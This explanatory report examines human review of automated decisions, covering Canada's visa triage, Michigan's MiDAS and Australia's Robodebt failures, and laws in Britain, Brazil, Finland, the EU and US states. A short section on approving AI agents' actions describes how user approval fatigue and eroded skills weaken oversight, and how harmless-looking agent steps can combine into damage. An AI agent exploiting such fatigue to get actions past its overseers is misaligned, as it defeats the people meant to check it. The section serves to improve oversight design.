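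In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She also argues that once a system flags a file as high-risk, officers look for reasons to refuse it.

The department tries to prevent this. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?*, citing the department's published impact assessment, that officers don't see the triage rules or the system's analysis of a file. An officer could still guess that the software had not approved an applicant, because fast-tracked files normally arrive with eligibility already settled. The blind check makes that guess less reliable, since some approved files look like all the others. IRCC also trains officers not to refuse a file just because it wasn't automatically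 approved.

Canada's automation isn't entirely one-sided, either. IRCC has another tool that learns from confirmed cases of fraud and similar misuse and flags applications that may need further verification. The tool can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers deciding a case don't receive its results directly. But extra verification can delay an innocent applicant.

Leaving refusals to staff doesn't guarantee that staff think hard about them. Officers use a separate program called Chinook, which the department says involves no AI. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains, in discussing a 2024 court case, that Chinook offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt.

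The impact assessment rates the triage system as moderate, level two of four, with "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Part of the justification is that the software only makes positive decisions, but this leaves out what happens to applicants it doesn't approve. Das and colleagues studied Reddit posts in which applicants compared waiting times and tried to work out how much money they needed to show. One pregnant woman, whose parents had been refused visas, was unsure whether they should try again before the birth. Such posts can't show whether the triage delayed anyone, and forum users aren't typical applicants, but the posts show that a late or unfavourable decision can matter a great deal.

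A fast lane can also favour some groups over others without refusing anybody. The department cites people it has approved in the past ten years as an example of simple applicants. If officers used to refuse people from one country too often, fewer people from that country now qualify for the fast lane. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes.

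An applicant who suspects this can do little about it. The lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to contest a triage classification and rarely learn how their file moved through the system. Refused applicants can ask the department to reconsider, or they can go to the Federal Court. But according to Meurrens Law, the court held in 2024 that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself unfair.

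### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making purchases, with little direction from the user. Many ask for permission as they go, and this routine review of single actions tires people quickly. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day, four of them for actions that could do serious damage, a user who reads 20 carefully without knowing which ones matter has about a 35% chance of reading any of the four.

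*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that heavy use of agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on users' own accounts, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens.

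Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design systems that interrupt users at a few well-chosen points and help them understand what the agent has been doing. They also want employers to rotate the people who supervise agents, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep practising the underlying work. They note that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasises letting users give instructions at the start and having the agent ask for help when needed, but they think such guidance overlooks what supervisors need.

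Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the need for the user's attention. An agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete a record, even if the user is too tired to check its work. The agent can do harmless work without asking, while the user concentrates on steps where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or publishing a document. But somebody has to decide beforehand which steps those are. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and steps that look harmless separately may do damage together.

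### Who chooses the threshold

Every design in this section depends on someone setting a threshold, and critics can fairly object that this gives developers power over public policy. In the benefits example, moving the threshold so that staff no longer review medium-confidence claims saves 500 hours a week and causes about nine more wrong decisions. An engineer could make that trade-off by changing one number, without having to defend it as a minister who proposed it in public would. An agency that accepts a vendor's default setting may not realise it has made a choice.

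Canada's triage shows how hard it can be for outsiders to examine such choices. The department keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud. Das and colleagues found that the system's impact assessment gives little information about which characteristics the system uses or how it defines complexity. A witness told the House of Commons immigration committee that nearly everything the public knew about the department's AI triage had come from heavily redacted records, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

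Preventing fraud is a good reason to hide the exact rules, since applicants could tailor their answers to them, but a poor reason to hide the results. The department could publish how many people from each country it fast-tracks, how long the others wait and how many of them officers eventually approve, without helping anyone cheat.

Industry can also gain influence through the rules meant to control it. Htin would let developers defend themselves in court by showing they followed any widely recognised standard. That gives developers a clear target, but also empowers whoever writes the standards. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that regulators who involve industry in this way risk coming under its control, and question whether companies that assess themselves will resist that pressure.

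Uniform human review also hides policy choices, because some handlers are much stricter than others. A written threshold applies to everyone, an auditor can test it, and an agency can change it in a day, but a bad threshold also harms everyone at once. A legislature could therefore require the agency, not the vendor, to set the threshold and to publish the expected errors and waiting times whenever the threshold changes.

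## Two automated benefit systems that failed, and what each safeguard would have caught

Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department each used software to accuse benefit recipients of owing money, and a great many of the accusations were wrong. Both programs followed simple rules that officials had chosen, and staff following them would have made the same mistakes. Defenders of mandates still often cite both cases to argue that a person should check the software's decisions. When a court approved a $20 million settlement for Michigan claimants, their lawyer Michael Pitt blamed "the use of algorithms instead of people to adjudicate unemployment claims" (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

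### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't match. The agency's rules treated claimants as having committed fraud if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, or if they ticked certain answers, even if they also said they had not meant to give false information. The software couldn't assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

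The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and took tax refunds and wages from people who didn't pay. It told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and charged her a penalty of $28,380.

The agency's own calculations caused some of the mismatches. When it had only an employer's quarterly total, it could spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a claimant earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant would appear to have hidden $500 in wages in each of those eight weeks, even after honestly reporting no earnings.

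Many people never saw the questionnaire. According to Government Technology, the system judged cases going back as far as 2007, and some claimants had moved or stopped checking their online accounts by the time the questionnaire went out. The form also didn't warn claimants that failing to answer would count against them.

### Error rates with and without staff

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state later settled a lawsuit by agreeing to review the old findings and suspend collection. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported results for 62,784 unappealed findings involving 49,910 people.

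| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed 43,928 findings in total, about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases in that review.

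Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud.

The published figures don't establish how many false accusations the investigators caught. The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases they reviewed, but the agency did not refer cases at random, and its figures leave out anyone an investigator cleared because they cover only people it penalised. If the investigators received cases just like those the computer decided alone, 85 of every 100 accusations would have been false. Assuming they upheld all 15 true ones, they must have cleared 73 of the false ones, or 86%, to leave 12 false accusations among 27, the 44% in the table. But the agency may instead have referred stronger cases, of which only 44% were false to begin with, and the investigators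 may have cleared nobody.

They also show that many false findings survived human involvement. Staff could decide cases themselves, but they applied the same rules as the software. In Michelle Davison's case, the court found employees' names beside every recorded step except one. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a notice sent there came back undelivered. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014, but it didn't resend the questionnaire and found her guilty of fraud 17 days later. Davison said she learned of this only when the agency took her tax refund. She appealed late and won in 2017.

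### Compensation and reform in Michigan

The state had refunded more than $20.8 million by early 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court also allowed claimants to seek damages. About 3,200 people share the resulting $20 million settlement, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. That is an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees.

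Claimants had less success against individual officials. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) summarises a federal appeal ruling that favoured the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

Michigan also changed its law. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) bars the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee or agent must examine the facts and "independently determine" that the violation was intentional. The agency may no longer use averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits, and it needs the employer's weekly figures to establish fraud over unreported earnings.

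### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on a similar shortcut. Tax records showed a person's annual income, while benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. If the person didn't explain a mismatch, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and claim back any benefit that the average didn't support.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. Assume for simplicity that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight with no reduction and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. This person earned nothing while on the benefit, so they owe nothing. But averaging their income over the year assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system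 calculates a debt of A$5,850.

Compliance officers used to investigate mismatches like this and could require an employer to supply pay records. Robodebt removed much of that work and left recipients to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier.

From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. These rulings helped the people who had appealed but did not stop the scheme. Decisions at that level were unpublished and didn't bind the department in other cases. The department didn't change its method, and it didn't challenge the rulings in a higher court, which could have settled the question for everyone. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, as it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

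A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was neither fair nor legal. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging conflicted with the law, and that the proposal ministers approved in 2015 did not warn them of the conflict.

The government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. It refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. In October 2024 Australia replaced the old tribunal with a new one and revived the Administrative Review Council, which can look for problems that affect many cases.

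### Routine review

A reviewer who had to obtain weekly or fortnightly pay records would probably have caught most of the averaging errors in both countries. This is an inference, but Michigan's own review supports it. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency said that 15% of its reversals so far that year followed new information from claimants it had reached.

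A reviewer who only had to approve the software's result would have caught much less. Under Michigan's rules, staff had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. In Australia, an officer told to accept averages would have found nothing wrong with the A$5,850 debt in the example.

The consulting firm CSG had advised Michigan to let the software only recommend decisions and to have an examiner review them. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, and CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Examiners might have overturned few accusations under those conditions.

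Federal rules already required public employees to investigate and decide these cases, but nobody enforced that requirement in time. According to a 2021 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a Labor Department official told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. The agency's director replied that staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. The department did not formally find a violation until that November, after the agency had switched off the automatic findings.

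### Validation before adoption

Testing MiDAS against its specification would not have exposed the problem. The director testified that, apart from occasional hiccups, "it did what we thought it was to do." The agency needed to compare the software's findings with what claimants had earned and intended.

A very small test of that kind could have been enough. If 85% of the automatic findings were false, the chance that five chosen at random would all be sound is 0.15⁵, or less than one in 10,000. The testers would have had to contact claimants and employers, because a file with an unanswered questionnaire looks the same whether the claimant is guilty or has moved house. Australia could have run its averaging method on old cases where officers already had payslips. Neither inquiry ran such a test, but averaging gives wrong results so predictably for people with irregular work that a fair sample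 would almost certainly have shown the errors.

Officials in both countries had also heard objections. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules, advice that "went unheeded". The public justification that Green proposes might have revealed such objections. But an agency can leave inconvenient advice out of a public report, as Australian officials did with the proposal to ministers. An outside body would probably have needed the power to demand the legal advice itself.

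### Appeal

Appeals gave Michigan strong evidence that something was wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state audit found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. The later review found that about 70% of the findings nobody had appealed were also wrong, so the low rate was not simply the result of innocent people being more likely to appeal.

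Appeals resolved just 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of all fraud findings. Many people learned of the accusation after the 30-day appeal deadline, and the notices didn't tell them that they could appeal late for good cause. Clear letters to current addresses would probably have brought in many more appeals, but the appeals system was already struggling. The backlog of cases awaiting a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), though that figure may include ordinary benefit disputes.

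Even appealing on time didn't always protect people. Grant Bauserman contested a demand for $19,910 before the deadline. The hearing office returned the case to the agency, which took Bauserman's tax refund in June 2015 and declared its own findings "null and void" three months later. A rule pausing collection during an appeal would have prevented the seizure.

The tribunal hearing Robodebt appeals ruled correctly more than two and a half years before the government stopped averaging income. Better access to appeals would have helped more people, but only a duty to apply the tribunal's reasoning to similar debts would have helped those who never appealed.

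### Audit

Michigan's Auditor General published its audit of the system in February 2016, according to the office's listing for *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), six months after the automatic findings were turned off. The director testified to stopping them because staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. This is some evidence that an earlier audit would have worked, since employees helped end the practice by noticing a pattern across cases.

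Another clue was the agency's penalty and interest fund, which grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. Better detection of real fraud could also have increased the fund, so an auditor would still have had to examine cases. An agency that collects the penalties has little reason to investigate why they are rising, which is a good argument for an outside auditor.

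An outside investigation can also miss the main fault. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and recommended improvements, but the averaging continued. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. Checking a random sample of debts against payslips would have depended much less on what officials chose to disclose.

### Design limits

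Both governments eventually restricted averaging, and the effect of an earlier ban can be roughly estimated from Michigan's figures. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. It attributed 72% of those reversals, about 4,950, to averaged quarterly wages. Without those cases, about 1,920 of 9,500 findings would have been wrong, or 20%. This assumes that the agency would not have accused the same people on other evidence. Some of those people may in fact have committed fraud, because the agency reversed these findings whenever an employer didn't supply weekly wages.

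That breakdown doesn't cover findings the computer made alone. For many of those, a ban on inferring intent from silence or a ticked box would probably have mattered more, because most reversals in the full review involved people who had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Limiting the software to flagging cases would have prevented all 40,195 automatic findings from being issued without review, though the 44% reversal rate among referred cases suggests that staff would still have needed better rules.

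In Australia, requiring evidence of actual fortnightly earnings before claiming a debt would have prevented the debts based only on averages, whether or not a person reviewed them. It would also have made some real debts harder to recover.

Stricter rules would also have let some people in Michigan keep money they had obtained dishonestly. The state's review upheld almost 19,000 fraud findings, and the agency complained that employers were often slow to provide weekly wages. But the rules the agency used produced more than twice as many false fraud findings as upheld ones, and exposed people to penalties of up to four times the benefits in dispute.

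## How legislatures have chosen between review and its substitutes

After MiDAS, Michigan's legislature required an employee or agent to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. Britain and Brazil have since relaxed or rejected requirements for human review, largely to help business. Finland lets public agencies automate some decisions under conditions that combine several substitutes for routine review.

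### Britain's retreat from abolition

When Britain left the EU, it kept Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In 2021 a government taskforce chaired by Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, recommended scrapping Article 22. Computer Weekly reported that the taskforce thought it was holding back Britain's AI industry. According to Tech Monitor, the taskforce called it "burdensome, costly and impractical" for organisations that wanted to automate routine processes. If ministers found abolition too radical, the taskforce wanted them at least to permit automated decisions and remove human review of them, which could have left refused applicants with no right to ask for a person to review their case.

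Elizabeth Denham, the outgoing head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, called the idea a "step backwards". HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021) reports that the ICO thought it would probably reduce trust in AI. Campaigners argued in Open Rights Group's *Removing the right to human review* that individuals would have to scrutinise decisions themselves, instead of the organisations that made them. One person told Tech Monitor that the industry had not called for the change.

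In 2022, UK ministers dropped their plan to remove Article 22. Law Gazette reported that they admitted the vast majority of respondents to a public consultation opposed the removal and saw human review as a key safeguard. Ministers proposed instead to change the article from a general prohibition into "a right to specific safeguards". In its response, the government described human oversight as a way to make decisions accountable and intelligible. These are the accountability and justificatory roles of review, and neither depends on the reviewer catching many errors.

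The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people. It must tell them about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

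In Britain, the benefits agency in the earlier example could therefore let software refuse an ordinary unemployment claim without first finding a law that authorises automation. A disability claim would be harder to automate, because the Act sets much the same conditions as before for decisions that use health data.

The rules differ for police, who may withhold all four safeguards if telling someone about an automated decision would prejudice an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. Parliament made this review compulsory because people can't request a review of a decision they don't know about.

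The test for the intelligence services is much looser. Under the Act, their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. The restriction apparently does not apply if an officer could intervene, even if none ever does.

### Criticism of the British law

The trade body techUK supported the reform, arguing that most automated decisions are low-risk, such as personalising a service, speeding up a login or doing an initial credit check. The last example is debatable, since a person who fails the initial check may not get the loan. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported.

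Another objection concerns Article 22D, which lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, decide by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warns that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where a person can't practicably influence the technology. A minister could also use it to tighten the rules, for example by ruling that clicking through a queue of refusals never counts.

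In *Recruitment Rewired*, Carter (2026) reports that the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most told the ICO that their software only supported decisions about job applicants, because a manager looked at the scores. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In one case study, software rates applicants green, amber or red. The manager has learned to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

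When a hiring manager reads only the files that software marks green, the software alone decides the rejections. This is the reverse of Canada's visa system, where software can approve people but officers decide the refusals. If the software wrongly marks 50 good applicants red, the manager may notice some weak applicants among the green files but will find none of the 50. The law requires meaningful involvement for each applicant, so an employer can't satisfy it by carefully reviewing only the successful ones.

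The ICO tells these employers either to review every applicant properly or to admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The new law makes the second option easier, because an employer no longer has to fit the decision into one of the old exceptions. That weakens the incentive to hire a token reviewer but doesn't remove it, because an employer who claims that a manager decides still avoids having to tell rejected applicants about the automation and handle their requests for human intervention.

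The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, goes beyond improving human review and calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee objects that current law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, making users responsible instead of designers. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions.

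*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the 20 recommendations from the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights would require approval before anyone could supply or use a system that poses a high risk to human rights. The committee would therefore add a form of licensing while keeping human review. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

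The committee took evidence from over 70 written submissions and ten hearings, a good way to learn what kinds of harm occur. But its inquiry began in July 2025, before the new articles applied, so its report is weak evidence of the articles' effects.

### Brazil's veto

In 2019 Brazil's Congress passed a bill that would have required a human (a "natural person") to carry out any review of an automated decision. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that clause on 8 July. In Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), he argued that making every solely automated decision open to human review would wreck the business plans of many companies, especially startups. He said it would also interfere with how banks assess credit risk, reduce lending and affect its price, with consequences for inflation and monetary policy.

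The president's argument would be much stronger against routine review than against the review on request that Congress had passed. If a lender makes a million automated decisions a year and 1% of applicants ask for a review, the reviews take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. That is less than two people's work if each has 1,500 productive hours a year. Reviewing all million decisions would take 250,000 hours, or about 167 people.

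Concern for startups was also a poor reason to reject the whole clause. The clause required the data protection authority to consider an organisation's size and nature, or how much data it processes, when writing the detailed rules. The authority might have been able to give small companies lighter duties.

The president could have made a better argument, based on accuracy. If reviewers often approve loans that the software rightly refused, lenders lose money and may charge other borrowers more. But the message contains no claim that human reviewers make worse decisions, and no figures on costs, requests or errors.

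Brazil's Congress overrode five of the president's nine vetoes on the data protection law but upheld his veto of the requirement that a human conduct reviews of automated decisions. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* explains that another machine may therefore carry out the review. People still have a right to request a review and to receive clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, according to LGPD Brazil's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*. If a company withholds that information as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the company.

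Review by a machine may still be useful, since a second program that can read a dismissal letter might correct a mistaken refusal. The right to review would be worth more if Brazilian law required the reviewer, human or machine, to consider new evidence. The authority is still working on the rules, and in May 2025 it summarised a public call for contributions, which Furtado describes in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*.

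### Finland's combination of safeguards

Finland's rules on automated public decisions came into force on 1 May 2023. Processes already in use had another 18 months to comply, according to Varma's *Automated decision-making*. The main conditions are in the Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003) and apply when software concludes a case without a person reviewing and approving the decision.

An agency may let software issue a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official could judge whether an applicant is too ill to work, and software could then apply the income limits and issue the decision.

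The software must follow rules that the agency has worked out in advance from the applicable law. The legal researcher Hirvonen (2023) describes the bill as limited to "rule-based" automation, and Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it uses no learning AI in these decisions. A risk score based on patterns in past cases does not seem to qualify.

A second law, the Act on Information Management in Public Administration, governs the preparation. Together, the two laws set requirements for the design, documentation, deployment and monitoring of automated decisions, according to Traficom. The agency also makes a formal decision to automate each type of case. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* says this decision document explains the grounds for automation and the applicable laws. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes its deployment decisions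 online.

The agency must tell the person affected that software decided the case and where to find the deployment decision. The person must be able to demand a correction free of charge, unless the software granted everything they asked for and nobody else is involved. The agency may not resolve that demand automatically. The exception for full approvals fits the argument that automated approvals need less protection than refusals.

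The general rules on administrative decisions add more protection. An agency must normally state the facts and legal provisions behind a decision. People have 30 days to request a correction. The agency usually can't enforce the decision until it is final, though urgent cases can be exceptions. An applicant who misses the deadline can still ask the agency within five years to correct a clear factual mistake, but can't appeal if it refuses.

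The table compares these rules with the British and Brazilian ones.

| | Britain (general rules) | Brazil | Finland (public agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What software may decide alone** | Most significant decisions, with limits on sensitive data | Article 20 sets no general limit | Cases that need no individual consideration, or where an official has already provided it |
| **What the person learns** | Information about the decision | Criteria and procedures, on request | That software decided, the reasons, and where to find the deployment decision |
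| **Who reviews on request** | A person | A person or a machine | A person |
| **What these rules require before use** | Nothing in Articles 22A–22D | Nothing in Article 20 | Written processing rules and a formal deployment decision |

Finland's conditions might have prevented much of the harm in Michigan and Australia. Michigan's software would not have been allowed to infer fraud from an unanswered questionnaire, because deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency requires individual consideration. Australian officials would have had to write down the averaging rule and identify the law that allowed it, when government lawyers had advised that the method conflicted with the law. Officials determined to go ahead might still have written a misleading justification.

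Errors caused by the outdated employment database would be harder to catch. Whether an applicant has a job is a factual question, so a Finnish agency could use software to decide it and refuse the claim. The applicant would get reasons and could have a person review the refusal for free, but only by objecting. The published deployment decision might show that the agency relies on the database, but not how often the database is wrong.

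Unlike Green's proposal, Finland's scheme lets the agency that wants to automate decide whether to deploy the system. Publication helps outsiders object, but they don't vote on the decision.

PRH explains that a draft decision its software prepares for an officer doesn't count as automated decision-making under the Act. An agency could therefore avoid the extra conditions by having an officer approve every draft, however quickly. The Act has the "solely" loophole too, although it otherwise relies little on routine review.

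Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki studied all the statements that people and organisations submitted while the government drafted the legislation. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, which republishes the university's account, criticises digital administration for overlooking ordinary citizens and turning them into quality controllers. Green makes the same complaint about appeals. Finland's duty to monitor automated decisions could relieve applicants of some of this checking, provided agencies look for errors in the cases of people who never complain.

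### The European Union and American states

The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. An institution that automates a decision because a contract makes it necessary can currently face the objection that a person could have made the decision instead. The Commission's text would remove that objection but keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The Council's early compromise text apparently dropped this change. Article 22 stays as it is until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

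The EU's top court has read Article 22 broadly, while Britain has loosened its own restriction on automated decisions. In its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the court confirmed that the article prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. It also held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines what happens next, so a lender can't avoid the article just by leaving the last step to a clerk.

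American states have been adding review duties, particularly in health insurance. Washington's law on denials of health benefits is one of several that states passed in 2025 and 2026. Because patients appeal so few denials, requiring a review protects many people who would not request one. A duty that covers only denials also leaves insurers free to automate approvals. But a doctor who has to sign hundreds of denials a day may barely review each one.

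Colorado took a broader approach in its 2024 law on high-risk AI, which combined impact assessments with a right to appeal that included human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law before it applied and later revised it. The revised version is due to take effect in January 2027.

### Data that would show the effects

It is too early to know what most of these laws have done, and no study seems to show whether any of them made decisions more accurate. Counting complaints wouldn't answer the question, because if more people request a human after a law changes, the software may have become worse or the letters may have become clearer.

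Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* points out that Britain's new rules are not retroactive, so researchers could compare decisions that the same organisation made before and after 5 February 2026. They would need to know which decisions software had made alone, how long people waited, who asked for a person and what happened to those requests. They would also need a blind review of a random sample from each period. If an organisation began automating only after the law changed, researchers could not separate the effect of automation from the effect of the new rules.

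Finland may allow a cleaner comparison. Some agencies were already using automated systems when the law took effect, and had 18 months to add the new documentation and notices. If the software stayed the same, a rise in successful corrections after an agency changed its letters would suggest the notices helped people find errors. Brazil's lenders could compare human reviews with software reviews by checking how many of the borrowers approved on review repaid their loans. They would learn much less about applicants rejected by both.

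Researchers could compare an insurer's decisions in Washington State with the same insurer's decisions in a state without a review duty. Independent clinicians would have to examine a sample of approvals and denials from both states, because fewer denials might only mean that reviewing doctors approve more treatment whether or not it is needed. Colorado's agencies and companies could similarly compare their decisions from before and after January 2027, but only if they keep records of the earlier ones.
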